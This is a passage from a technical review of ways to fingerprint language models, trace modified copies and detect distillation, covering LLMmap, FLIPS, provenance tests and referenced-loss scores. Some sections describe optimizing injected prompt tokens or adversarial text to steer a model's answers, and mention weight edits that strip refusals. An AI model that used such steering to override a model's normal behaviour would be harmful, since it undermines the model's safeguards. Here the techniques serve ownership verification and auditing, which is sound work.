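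Sun and colleagues demonstrated this by training the classifier without one model and then testing it on that model's answers. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five commercial models for this experiment. The classifier attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT (their name for GPT-4o) when Grok was left out, and 76.0 percent of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4 when DeepSeek was left out. Sun and colleagues read these results as a measure of which models resemble each other, which is reasonable if the reader knows that the true source was missing. An auditor who did not know that might have accused Grok's developer of reselling ChatGPT.

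*Open-set* identification allows the answer "none of these". Pasquini and colleagues built an open-set version of LLMmap, whose network produces a signature of 384 numbers instead of a model's name. They trained it on pairs of answer sets to give similar signatures when both sets come from the same model and dissimilar ones when they do not. The tester stores a signature for every known model and looks for the one closest to the unknown source's.

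The stored list can grow without any new training, so a tester can add a model on the day of its release. Accuracy was 91 percent for models used to train the network, and 81 percent for other models whose signatures were on the list. When the list had no signature for the true model, a further classifier had to judge whether the closest match was close enough. It was right about 82 percent of the time.

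Those figures are for genuine models under unfamiliar instructions. Models with altered weights can be harder to identify. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used the published LLMmap network to look for the parent model of each of 22 suspects. The network ranked the true parent first for five suspects and in the top three for 11.

### The same model in different configurations

LLMmap ignores hidden instructions and settings, which helps someone who wants to know which model an application uses. This is a problem for a regulator who has tested a system for safety and wants to know whether the public is now using the system that passed. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose weights someone has edited so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. LLMmap generally identifies the edited version as the original, which would mislead the regulator, although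 a copyright owner would welcome the result.

FLIPS therefore tries to identify a particular configuration, by which Richardeau and colleagues mean the exact weights together with the instructions and sampling settings. Its probe asks for 500 symbols drawn at random from a set of two, such as the words "car" and "sun". Models are bad at this. In general, the two words had similar probabilities (within a factor of two) at fewer than a quarter of the steps, so the model's own leanings settled most of the choices. The program converts the reply into zeros and ones and computes statistics such as how often the symbol changes, how long the longest run is and how often a one follows two zeros. A classifier then assigns a probability to each known configuration, and FLIPS combines the evidence from $n$ replies by adding logarithms:

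$$s_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(k \mid x_i).$$

The configuration with the highest total points to the underlying model, and a second classifier then chooses among that model's configurations.

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of 96 percent over 237 configurations of 25 models, or 90 percent when some were missing from the list, compared with 35 percent for a version of LLMmap retrained on the same task. These figures are unreliable because of an error described in the paper's own erratum. Some of the statistics have no value for some sequences, and the researchers' program filled each gap with the average for that configuration. It computed the averages before separating the training answers from the test answers, so the filled-in values revealed the correct label. Without the leak, the original method's accuracy with eight replies was 24.6 percent instead of 96.2. Researchers at another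 laboratory had spotted the mistake.

Richardeau and colleagues then improved the method, which now identifies 60.1 percent of configurations from eight replies and 76.6 percent from 32, as long as every configuration is on the list. The retrained LLMmap reaches 33.4 percent at best. Guessing would be right less than half a percent of the time, so FLIPS does pick up differences between configurations. It almost always gets the underlying model right, and most of its mistakes concern the instructions or the numerical precision of the weights. Two sets of instructions that differed only in whether the model should play a conservative or a liberal were among the hardest to recognise, at 57 and 55 percent.

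FLIPS is still poor at detecting unknown configurations. In the open-set test, 9.6 percent of the samples came from configurations that were not on the list. FLIPS flagged 41.1 percent of these as unknown, but only 22.9 percent of all its flags were correct. In a batch of 1,000 samples, it would catch about 39 of the 96 unknown ones and raise about 133 false alarms. It performed poorly because most unlisted configurations were nearly identical to a listed one, differing only in temperature, for example. Detection improved considerably when every unlisted configuration differed from all the listed ones in at least two respects. However, a regulator would often be looking for the small changes that FLIPS misses, such as a single edit to the instructions.

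### Recognising an agent in conversation

An *agent* is a model that carries out a conversation or task under standing instructions, often with tools such as a search engine or a booking system. Two agents may share a model and behave quite differently. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, are interested in scams, where an investigator may want to know which model a scammer uses, or whether two scam accounts run the same agent. Odd probes might alert the scammer, so a second model, called the detective, has an ordinary conversation with the target about a topic such as customer support or a negotiation.

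Their first task is to name the target's model from a list of six. A classifier that used word frequencies, punctuation and reply length was right 98 percent of the time, and separated two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with 95 percent accuracy. Unlike Pasquini and colleagues, they do not say they kept the test instructions out of the training data for this task, so accuracy might be lower for an agent with unfamiliar instructions.

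The same approach can also identify the instructions, if the tester has about 1,000 labelled conversations for each candidate. Given two candidates, it was right 91.4 percent of the time on average. It could almost always distinguish instructions from a short summary of them, but its accuracy fell below 80 percent when one candidate was a paraphrase of the other.

Real scammers can write new instructions at any time, so nobody will have labelled conversations for every set. White and colleagues' second task doesn't need them. A program reads two conversations together and scores how likely they are to come from the same agent. The researchers trained it on agents with 15 sets of instructions and tested it on five others. To make the task hard, they built every mismatched pair from two agents that ran the same model and differed only in their instructions.

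The *AUC* is the chance that a matching pair scores higher than a mismatched one, and guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. With 50 conversations, at a setting that wrongly links 7.3 percent of mismatched agents, the program finds 76 percent of the true matches. Comparing one scam account with 1,000 unrelated ones at this setting would produce about 73 false links, so the program is useful for narrowing a search, but its matches are risky grounds for an accusation.

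The program also worked on deployed systems. White and colleagues collected 50 conversations with each of five airlines' assistants, removed the airlines' names and replaced details such as destinations and flight numbers. The AUC was 0.87 from one pair of conversations and 0.93 from 50. But airlines have different rules on baggage and refunds, so some of the signal may come from those rules rather than the assistants' manner.

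The program first scored 0.96 on conversations with suspected scammers, but many accounts reused the same scripted messages. After the researchers removed the repeats, the score fell to 0.81. In this test, a match meant that both conversations came from the same account, which is easy to verify but is not what an investigator most wants to know. The program has not been tested on linking two accounts run by the same criminals.

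This work largely leaves out the tools that agents use. White and colleagues define an agent only by its model and instructions. The airline assistants may well have used tools, but the researchers could not inspect their internals. Richardeau and colleagues expect an agent to remain identifiable however elaborate its software, because a language model still generates its text, but they have not tested this.

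### Why a model's name is poor evidence

Asking a model who it is would be much simpler than any of these methods, but the answer is unreliable because a model has no special access to the facts about its own origin. Unless its developer has trained it to give its name, or put the name in its instructions, it gives whatever answer its training makes likely. Pasquini and colleagues found that only a small minority of the models they tested could correctly give their name or origin, and those usually gave only the family, not the version. Many named another developer's model. Upstage's SOLAR answered that it was GPT-3, and one of Google's Gemma models answered sometimes with Jasper and sometimes with GPT-3.

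Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, measured how common such mistakes are. They asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity, some in a language other than the main one of the developer's country, and stopped at the first wrong answer. Seven models gave a wrong answer. This method counts a model that is wrong once the same as one that is always wrong, so it does not measure how often a user would meet the problem. *Just Ask* (2026) found a similar share among newer systems, with 11 of 41 models claiming to come from another developer, most often OpenAI.

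A wrong name does not prove copying either. Li and colleagues compared how often the models used each part of speech, and found that those giving a wrong name had distinct patterns of their own. They conclude that the false names were hallucinations (plausible inventions), not signs that one developer had reused another's model. The comparison is good evidence against a relay or a close copy, but much weaker evidence against training on another model's answers, because a model can pick up a name that way and still write differently. Pasquini and colleagues think such training is the usual cause of wrong names, and that the answers typically come from OpenAI's models. But the developer may have picked up those answers by accident from web pages, as DeepSeek says it did.

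Even so, "Who created you?" was one of LLMmap's more useful probes. The answers are often false, but they are consistent, and they differ even between closely related models. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium correctly answers that it is Phi, while the smaller Phi-3-mini answers that it is GPT-4. A tester checking a service that claims to offer Phi-3-mini should therefore expect the answer "GPT-4", and would have some reason to look more closely if the model gave the right name.

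## Testing whether a model is a modified copy of another

LLMmap tended to confuse Llama-3 70B with Smaug, a model derived from it. This makes it harder to identify the exact model, but it is useful to an owner who suspects copying, because it suggests that a model can still answer like the original after further training.

A two-sample test does not use this clue. With enough answers, it will reject both a modified copy and every unrelated model, so the tester learns nothing about ancestry. Ranking models by Gao and colleagues' distance does not help much either. When Shao and colleagues tried this on models that other people had made by further training, the AUC for separating descendants from unrelated models was 0.505, barely better than guessing.

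The useful question is whether the suspect is more like the original than unrelated models are.

### Matching tokens and control models

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) imagine a startup that downloads another company's model, trains it a little more and claims to have built it from scratch. Their test needs only the text that the suspect model produces. The tester starts with a large set of unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". Sentences with an obvious continuation don't help to tell models apart, since nearly every model would follow "To be or not to" with "be".

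The tester sends each prompt to the suspect and to its supposed parent, and keeps only the first token of each reply. The test uses each model's most probable token. If a service samples at random, the tester can repeat the prompt and take the most frequent answer. The similarity of the two models is the share of prompts on which their tokens match:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_j)=g(x_j)\},$$

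where $f$ is the supposed parent, $g$ is the suspect and $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the prompts.

No fixed value of $\mu$ proves descent. In the larger of the two collections that Nikolić and colleagues assembled, the average pair of separately trained models agreed on 33 percent of prompts, but two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 agreed on 64 percent. The tester therefore also measures the suspect's similarity to several *control models*, which do the same kind of work as the supposed parent but are clearly not ancestors of the suspect. For a supposed parent that is a French model for writing Python code, the best controls are other French models for writing Python code.

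The suspect counts as a descendant only if it matches the supposed parent significantly more often than it matches every control. For each control, the tester computes a p-value for the difference between the two shares. Making more comparisons increases the chance of a false positive, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and requires the $k$-th to be no larger than $\alpha/(m-k+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the significance level.

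Suppose a tester uses 1,000 prompts, three controls and a 5 percent significance level, and the suspect matches its supposed parent on 420 prompts.

| Control | Matches with the suspect | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 300 | 0.00000001 | 0.017 |
| B | 330 | 0.00002 | 0.025 |
| A | 360 | 0.003 | 0.050 |

All three p-values are below their limits, so the tester concludes that the suspect descends from the supposed parent. With the same percentages on only 100 prompts, the p-values would be 0.04, 0.09 and 0.19. The smallest would exceed its limit, so the tester could not draw any conclusion.

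The correction is stricter than necessary when the tester is checking only one possible parent. The suspect must beat every control, so a chance result in one comparison cannot produce an accusation, and a significance threshold of 0.05 for each comparison would already keep the false-positive rate at 5 percent.

That rate covers only chance in the draw of prompts, not a bad choice of controls, which is the greater danger. Suppose the original's developer also trained a sibling model on much the same data, and the suspect matches the sibling on 410 prompts. If the tester adds the sibling as a fourth control, the p-value for that comparison is 0.33 and the test misses a genuine copy. But if someone built the suspect from the sibling and the tester left the sibling out, the suspect might still match the original more often than it matches the other three controls, and the tester would name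 the wrong parent.

### How often the test is right

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on models from Hugging Face, a public repository. Their smaller collection had ten well-known models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and ten descendants of each. The larger collection had 57 parents with under a billion weights, 383 descendants and 148 models with no known parent. When a model's page did not state its origin, the researchers inferred it from names, descriptions or similar weights, so some labels in the larger collection may be wrong.

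With 3,000 prompts, between 90 and 95 percent of the test's positive verdicts were correct (its *precision*). The test found 89 percent of the real descendants in the smaller collection and 82 percent in the larger one (its *recall*).

More prompts raised recall but lowered precision. In the larger collection, recall rose from 56 to 77 percent and precision fell from 95 to 92 percent when the number of prompts increased from 500 to 2,000. With few prompts the test detects only strong resemblances, which usually come from descent, but adding prompts lets it also detect weak ones that have other causes.

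Precision rose to nearly 100 percent when the researchers named a proposed parent in advance, instead of making the test find the parent among all the candidates. However, they made their false accusations by pairing each descendant with a randomly chosen model that was not its parent. A real accuser would choose a suspect because it resembled the accuser's model, and such cases are harder. Precision would also be lower in a market where most suspects were innocent. Every suspect in the smaller collection had a parent there, so the only possible false accusation was to name the wrong parent.

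The experiments confirm that the test depends heavily on its controls. With only four controls, drawn at random, precision fell to 55 percent in the smaller collection and below 10 percent in the larger one, which included specialised medical and coding models. A careful tester would choose better controls than a random draw, but would have to justify the choice.

A test can use fewer prompts if they are better chosen. Nikolić and colleagues generated 64 candidates for each prompt they needed and kept the one on which the known models disagreed most. This reduced the two GPT-2 models' rate of agreement from 64 percent of prompts to 16 percent, and 500 selected prompts worked as well as 3,000 unselected ones.

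### Building probes from the original's weights

An owner who has the original's weights can also build prompts to test for copies. A program starts with an ordinary prompt and changes parts of it, checking the effect on the original each time, until the original gives an answer that other models are unlikely to give. The owner then sends several such prompts to the suspect. If the suspect gives the original's answer to enough of them, it is probably the original or a descendant.

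It is hard to make a probe that also works on a model's descendants. TRAP, an early method of this kind, searches for text that makes the original model reply with a particular number. It was designed to recognise one exact model, and further training can easily stop the text from producing that number.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, by researchers from Duke University and Ant Group, uses a weaker effect and many more probes. *Prompt injection* means inserting text into a model's input that overrides its normal behaviour. Each of the 300 probes concerns two words of the same kind, such as "cat" and "dog". It consists of an instruction to output a random word, followed by 20 tokens. The program adjusts these tokens to try to make the original model slightly more likely to output the first word than the second, and at least as likely to output the first word as all the remaining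 words together.

The preference is deliberately slight because almost any model would follow a strong push towards "cat", while an unrelated model would share a slight preference only by chance. Some of these preferences will flip in a modified copy too, so the tester counts how many of the 300 stay the same.

If the suspect returns only text, the tester sends each of the 300 probes 100 times, for a total of 30,000 requests, and notes which of the two words comes up more often for each probe. The suspect counts as a descendant if the share of its 300 preferences that match the original's reaches a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off by measuring the same share for 13 unrelated models and adding 1.64 standard deviations to the average. If those models matched the original on an average of 50 percent of probes, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the cut-off would be 58.2 percent.

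The researchers tested five base models against 463 further-trained models and 230 compressed ones. From text alone, they detected between 87 and 96 percent of the further-trained descendants, depending on the base model, and between 81 and 98 percent of the compressed ones. The false positive rate never exceeded 1.5 percent. They also detected 64 of 70 models made by merging Llama-3 8B with other models.

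These results are much better than TRAP's. With Llama-3 8B as the original, TRAP detected 60 percent of further-trained descendants but also wrongly flagged half of the unrelated models. Still, the low false-positive rate depends on the settings, and it rose to 9.3 percent for Llama-3 8B when the researchers sent each probe 200 times instead of 100.

They attribute most of their misses to descendants that further training had badly damaged. This explanation fits Mistral, whose missed descendants had lost about 22 points on their worst of three standard exams. It is less convincing for the other four base models, whose missed descendants had lost an average of 6 to 9 points. Many of those descendants were probably still worth copying.

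*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions so that the tester does not have to interpret free text. The owner records the original model's normal answer to a question, say B, and picks another that it would hardly ever give, say D. A program then searches for text that makes the original model choose D when added to the question. The tester sends the altered questions to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the answer the owner picked. Any response that is not clearly A, B, C or D counts as a miss.

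To decide which probes to keep, Wu and colleagues use the log-odds of the target answer, $L = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability that the original gives it. A probe's margin is

$$\Gamma = \min\{L_{\text{after}},\, -L_{\text{before}}\},$$

which is large only if the answer was unlikely before the change and likely after it. If the extra text raises the probability of D from 5 to 90 percent, the two terms are 2.20 and 2.94, and the margin is 2.20. If D already had a probability of 40 percent, the margin would be only 0.41, and rightly so, because many unrelated models might choose D as well.

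Wu and colleagues found that very strong changes to a question can push unrelated models to the target answer too, so they stop the search early rather than seek the largest possible margin.

Their average AUC over four model families was 0.986. It was 1 for three families, which implies about 0.944 for the fourth. TRAP scored 0.793 on the same models.

### The gap between weights and answers

Researchers who propose a method usually choose the models they test it on, and the scores tend to be high. *DuFFin* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares models partly by their answers to exam questions, on the theory that further training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. It reports a score above 0.99 on a related measure, using 32 suspect models. Shao and colleagues built a common benchmark, LeaFBench, to compare methods on equal terms.

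Their survey first sorts methods by what the tester can see. A tester with access to the suspect model's weights can compare those weights, the internal signals they produce as the model reads a text, or the gradients, which show how training would adjust the weights. The survey divides methods that need only the model's answers into *untargeted* fingerprinting, which compares replies to general questions (as LLMmap does), and *targeted* fingerprinting, which checks for particular replies to particular probes (as TRAP does).

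LeaFBench contains 149 models and configurations built from seven base models. Some have different weights from their parent, and others have the same weights but different instructions, sampling settings or supporting documents. The researchers compared each one with 13 possible originals, running eight methods on each of the 1,937 pairs. The eight methods did not include Nikolić and colleagues' test or the prompt-injection probes.

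The two methods that compare weights directly, HuRef and PDF, had AUCs of 0.994 and 0.995. REEF, which uses the internal signals, reached 0.896. TRAP was the best of the methods that use only answers, at 0.712. The difference matters most to an accuser who must avoid false accusations. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, HuRef found 94 percent of descendants and PDF found 99 percent, while no answer-only method found more than 36 percent.

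Scores from different collections are hard to compare. ZeroPrint, the method in *Reading Between the Lines*, had an AUC of 0.913 in Wu and colleagues' experiments but only 0.720 on LeaFBench. The 0.986 that Wu and colleagues report for their own method might also be lower on another collection.

ZeroPrint is an attempt to recover some of what answers hide about weights. Several of the survey's authors developed it. Instead of comparing answers, it compares how answers change when the question changes slightly. The reasoning starts from a single artificial neuron, which turns an input $X$ into an output $Y = f(WX+K)$, where $W$ is the weight, $K$ is a constant and $f$ is a function that bends the result and so obscures the weight. The rate at which the output responds to the input is

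$$\frac{dY}{dX} = W f'(WX+K),$$

where the weight appears as a direct factor. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that this rate carries at least four times as much information about $W$ as the output does. The proof covers one neuron, not a whole language model.

A tester who sees only text cannot compute the rate and has to estimate it from inputs and outputs, which is what *zeroth-order* estimation means. ZeroPrint takes two pieces of unfinished computer code and makes four variants of each by swapping words for others with similar meanings. It sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, turns prompts and replies into embeddings, and fits a matrix $J$ for each piece of code so that

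$$\Delta y \approx J\,\Delta x,$$

where $\Delta x$ is the change in the prompt's embedding and $\Delta y$ the change in the reply's. The average of the two matrices is the fingerprint. Each matrix has about 590,000 entries, and the program estimates them from just four pairs of changes, so the result can only be a rough sketch of how the model responds.

With these 200 requests, ZeroPrint's AUC was 0.720, only 0.008 above TRAP's, and both scores varied by more than that between runs. With 600 requests, using 14 variants of each piece of code, it reached 0.778, about a third of the way from TRAP's score to REEF's. This is some evidence that changes in answers carry extra information, but ZeroPrint still scores far below methods that read the weights.

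### Which modifications hide a copy best

Shao and colleagues also calculated the AUC for each kind of modification. HuRef reads the weights and the other three methods see only answers.

| Modification | HuRef | TRAP | Gao and colleagues' distance | LLMmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General further training | 0.984 | 0.619 | 0.505 | 0.535 |
| Further training of a small part of the weights | 1.000 | 0.661 | 0.509 | 0.566 |
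| Merging with another model | 0.985 | 0.670 | 0.568 | 0.579 |
| Compression | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.589 | 0.551 |
| Distillation | 1.000 | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.515 |
| Added general instructions | Weights unchanged | 0.728 | 0.659 | 0.650 |

Distillation and general further training weaken the answer-only methods most, while added instructions weaken them comparatively little. Compression does little to hide a copy, at least from TRAP, because a compressed model still behaves much like the original.

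Copies of a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, are harder to trace than copies of a finished assistant. TRAP's AUC was 0.545 when the original was the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and 0.839 when it was the instruction-following version. Shao and colleagues suggest that base models give more varied answers and so leave a weaker fingerprint. Many descendants of a base model have also gone through instruction training and further changes, which may make them harder to trace because they are further from the original.

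HuRef, which uses only weights, separated the distilled models perfectly from unrelated ones. The distilled models evidently started from the original's weights and then learned from a different teacher, as DeepSeek's Qwen-based student of R1 did. The distillation row therefore shows how well that training hides the original model.

None of these experiments measures how often the tests would detect a student trained from scratch on the original's outputs, which inherits no weights. The tests work because a modified copy starts with its parent's weights and usually changes them only to a limited extent, since changing them much more would cost nearly as much as training a new model. A student starts from different weights. It may learn the teacher's typical answers without learning a faint preference for "cat" over "dog" on a strange prompt that its training never included, so a negative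 result does not rule out distillation. A positive result is also ambiguous, because Nikolić and colleagues' test counts matching tokens, and a clone that had learned the original's answers closely enough could score higher than every control without containing any of the original's weights.

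## Detecting that a model was trained on another's outputs

If a model didn't inherit the original's weights, a tester who suspects distillation has to look for what the model learned from the original's answers. Distillation is harder to establish than shared weights, because the model could have learned the same things elsewhere.

A model that shares another's habits may have picked them up from web pages, as DeepSeek says of R1's base model. Two models may also have learned the same habits from a third. If developers B and C both train on model A's answers, their models will share some of A's habits, and a tester who compares only those two models may conclude that one copied the other. A model trained on another's answers also keeps many of the habits it had before that training.

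### Why the closest match may not be the teacher

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that measuring how similar a student's answers were to each candidate's identified the true teacher barely better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.52. They made the students by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the answers of five larger models. In one case the true teacher was the smaller of two Llama models. On a set of science questions, the similarity between the student's word counts and its teacher's was 0.54, while the larger Llama and an unrelated model, Mixtral, both scored 0.56.

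They also measured how well each candidate teacher predicted the student's text, since a language model is usually good at predicting its own writing. This method failed too. Gemma, for example, was unusually bad at predicting its own student's summaries of film reviews.

### Measuring what the training changed

Rawat and colleagues turn the comparison round and score each candidate's answers by how much better the student predicts them than its earlier version does. Their measure of prediction is the *loss*,

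$$\mathcal{L}_M = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y$ is a candidate teacher's answer to prompt $x$, $n$ is the number of tokens in it, and $M$ is the model doing the predicting. A low loss means that the model gave the text a high probability. The score for a candidate is

$$f = -(\mathcal{L}_S - \mathcal{L}_R),$$

where $S$ is the student and $R$ is the reference model, ideally the version from just before the distillation.

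Suppose two candidate teachers produce these losses:

| Source of the text | Loss under the student | Loss under the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Teacher B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The student predicts B's text better, so a test that uses only the student's likelihoods picks B. But the earlier version of the student, which serves as the reference, also predicted B's text well, perhaps because B writes plainly. Training improved the student's predictions of A's text far more, so the referenced score picks A. A's score of 0.4 means that the student gives A's tokens, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times the probability that the reference gave them ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$). For B the factor is only about 1.1.

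Subtracting the reference's loss removes much of the resemblance that comes from older web pages both versions were trained on. It cannot remove the effect of anything else the developer added between the two versions, such as newer web pages containing A's answers.

To test the score, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students from four small base models (two Qwen models, a Llama and a Gemma). Each student learned from about 1,000 answers by one of three teachers, mostly to mathematics and reasoning questions. They kept the 19 students whose results improved on two mathematics exams. A fourth candidate teacher, Gemma-3 27B, had taught none of the students. The tester drew the probes from a different collection of questions than the one used for training.

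| True teacher | Students | Identified by raw likelihood | Identified by referenced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 7 | 28.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 0% | 100% |

Raw likelihood identified the teacher for only two of the 19 students, which is worse than guessing among four candidates. A method that picks the most predictable text will keep picking the same candidates, whichever model was the teacher. The referenced score still identified all 19 teachers when the probes were requests for code. In a separate check on one Qwen model, 32 training examples were enough for the score to identify each of the three teachers.

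Some simpler comparisons did work for the students taught by Llama. Rawat and colleagues measured how well each candidate teacher predicted a student's text, as Wadhwa and colleagues had done. They identified the correct teacher for all seven of Llama's students but for none of the six taught by GPT-OSS. Llama's conspicuous formatting may have helped, since all 200 of its answers that the researchers checked had numbered step headings.

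### From a ranking to a verdict

A tester also needs to know whether the leading candidate could have won by luck. Rawat and colleagues named the true teacher in advance, measured the share of individual probes on which it ranked first, and compared that share with the 25 percent expected if all four candidates were equally likely to win. The p-values for the 19 students ranged from $3.5 \times 10^{-71}$ to $3.9 \times 10^{-121}$. The smaller value is the probability of ranking first on all 200 probes with a one-in-four chance on each.

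These numbers rule out a lucky choice of probes, but they don't establish distillation. The candidates write differently, so they wouldn't have equal chances of winning even if none of them had taught the student. One might win nearly every probe, and with enough probes get a tiny p-value, because its style happens to fit the developer's other changes to the student.

Rawat and colleagues therefore tested separately whether a model was distilled from any of the listed candidates. The test required the leading candidate to clear a minimum margin, which they set using students whose teachers they knew. They ran it on each student twice, once with the true teacher among the candidates and once without it, so that any accusation in the second run was a false positive.

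| True teacher | Detected when listed | Falsely accused another model, teacher known when setting the margin | Falsely accused another model, teacher new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

When other students of the same teacher were used to set the margin, the test produced no false positives in 19 cases. Even taken at face value, that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 15 percent. When the teacher was new, the test produced 5 false positives in 19 cases. Teachers leave signals of very different strength, so a margin that suits one may be far too high or too low for another. The Llama teacher always ranked first, but its signal was usually too faint to count as a detection.

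The perfect identification scores thus come from an easier task than most accusers face. The student model was known to have learned from one of four models, and the test only had to identify which one. An accuser usually doesn't know whether the suspect model was trained on another model's outputs at all.

The score also worked on students that other people had made. Rawat and colleagues tested the six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, plus s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained on R1's answers. R1 ranked first among ten candidates for all seven. When they set the margin on six of these students and applied it to the seventh, the test detected R1 in six cases out of seven and made no false accusations when R1 was not among the candidates. But setting the margin this way requires other known students of R1, and nobody has such a collection for a new suspect. With the margin from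 the laboratory students, the verdict was right in only 15 cases out of 28, about as often as a coin toss.

### What the referenced score needs

The tester must be able to give the suspect model text it did not write and see the probability it assigns to every token. Anyone who can run the model on their own computer can do this, but it is not possible through an API that returns probabilities only for text the model itself writes.

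The reference model has to be close to the suspect. The score identified a GPT-OSS teacher every time for students made from an instruction-following Llama model when that same model was the reference, but never when the reference was a Llama version not yet trained to follow instructions. A tester could easily choose such a version because it belongs to the same family. The subtraction then presumably measures the instruction training as well as the distillation.

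The method also depends on seeing the candidate's full output. A reasoning model such as R1 writes out its working, called a *reasoning trace*, before its final answer, and the trace is usually much longer than the answer. When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's traces and scored only its answers, they no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any of the seven students. This limits the method for teachers such as OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning outsiders can see only in summary.

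The tester also doesn't know what instructions the developer gave the teacher when collecting its answers. In one experiment, the Llama teacher had followed a specialised template that changed its style considerably, and the score identified the correct teacher for only two of the four students. Showing each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers first, so that it would imitate their format, raised this to three.

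Each student model in the controlled experiments learned from a single teacher through supervised training in the final stage of its development. Commercial models often go through several training stages and may have several teachers. Rawat and colleagues say they don't know which model their method would identify if one teacher wrote the answers and another rewrote them. An owner who tests only for its own model can also make a false accusation if the suspect's real teacher learned from that model. Ranking the candidates cannot resolve such cases of mixed ancestry.

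### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then tested three well-known models that are suspected of having been trained on another model's outputs, but whose training history is not public. They call the results preliminary, and the evidence is much better for one model than for the other two.

The strongest case concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Its natural reference is QwQ-32B-Preview, released in November 2024, two months before R1. QwQ-32B improved on the preview clearly more at predicting R1's text than at predicting any other candidate's, on both sets of questions. This is consistent with distillation from R1 between the two releases, but also with training on the outputs of another model that had learned from R1, or on R1 answers that Alibaba found on the web.

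For DeepSeek-R1 itself, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller model, so the score reflects every change between it and R1 and cannot isolate one source of training data.

R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as possible teachers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. GPT-OSS has no suitable earlier version to use as a reference, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, though they consider it unlikely to be reliable. R1 might also rank high because both it and GPT-OSS learned from o1. The score ranked o1 low, but o1's reasoning traces are hidden, which would lower its score even if it were the teacher.

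Rawat and colleagues added a second test for o1's influence, based on special characters such as bullet points and mathematical symbols. They prepared two versions of each o1 answer, one with these characters intact and one with each replaced by a code, such as \u2022 for a bullet. They then measured how much the codes raised the loss, relative to the reference. A model that had learned o1's use of special characters should predict the coded version less well.

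The rise was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students that the researchers had trained on o1's output. It was near zero for most models with no expected connection to o1, though one Gemma model reached 0.037. R1's rise was 0.937, more than 12 times the largest among the four students.

R1's result could be so large because R1 was trained on far more of o1's output than the laboratory students were. But it could also be due to the choice of reference. The control models had references from the same family and usually the previous generation, while R1's reference was much more remote. This choice makes a large difference. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rise was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with the smaller GPT-OSS model. A fair control for R1 would be a recent reasoning model that was not trained on o1's output, compared with an equally old ancestor.

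OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, employs one of the paper's authors and helped fund the research. This is a reason to want an independent replication of the R1 result, although the paper also raises a possibility unfavourable to OpenAI, that its own GPT-OSS was trained partly on R1's outputs.

### Finding the teacher by grammar

A tester who sees only the student's text can still look for patterns in its grammar as well as its choice of words. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for sequences of four. For example, "The old surgeon smiled" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They collected the 50 most common sequences in the five teachers' answers and trained a simple classifier to identify the teacher from them. They then tested whether the classifier could identify each student's teacher from the student's text.

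Grammar patterns gave 51 to 71 percent accuracy on seven sets of tasks, compared with 20 percent for guessing, so students do keep some of their teacher's sentence structure. Grammar patterns were 13 points more accurate than ordinary word sequences on one set of common-sense questions, but only two or three points more accurate on three other sets, and one point less accurate on general instructions.

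This method needs neither token probabilities nor an earlier version of the student, but its results are far from enough to support an accusation. Each student was a small model trained for a narrow task, and its true teacher was always one of the five candidates. A large commercial model has strong writing habits of its own, and further training may remove the teacher's. Wadhwa and colleagues say the practical implications of their accuracy figures are unclear.

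### Choosing probes with the student's weights

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, assume that the tester has the student's weights and can send inputs to each candidate teacher. They studied image classifiers and text-to-image models, not language models.

For classifiers, their program uses the student's weights to generate artificial images that the student labels with high confidence. The idea is that both student and teacher may have learned the same peculiarities there. The tester shows the images to every candidate and measures the distance $\delta_i$ between the student's and the candidate's probabilities for image $i$. One version of the score is

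$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\delta_i + \epsilon},$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The candidate with the highest score is the suspected teacher.

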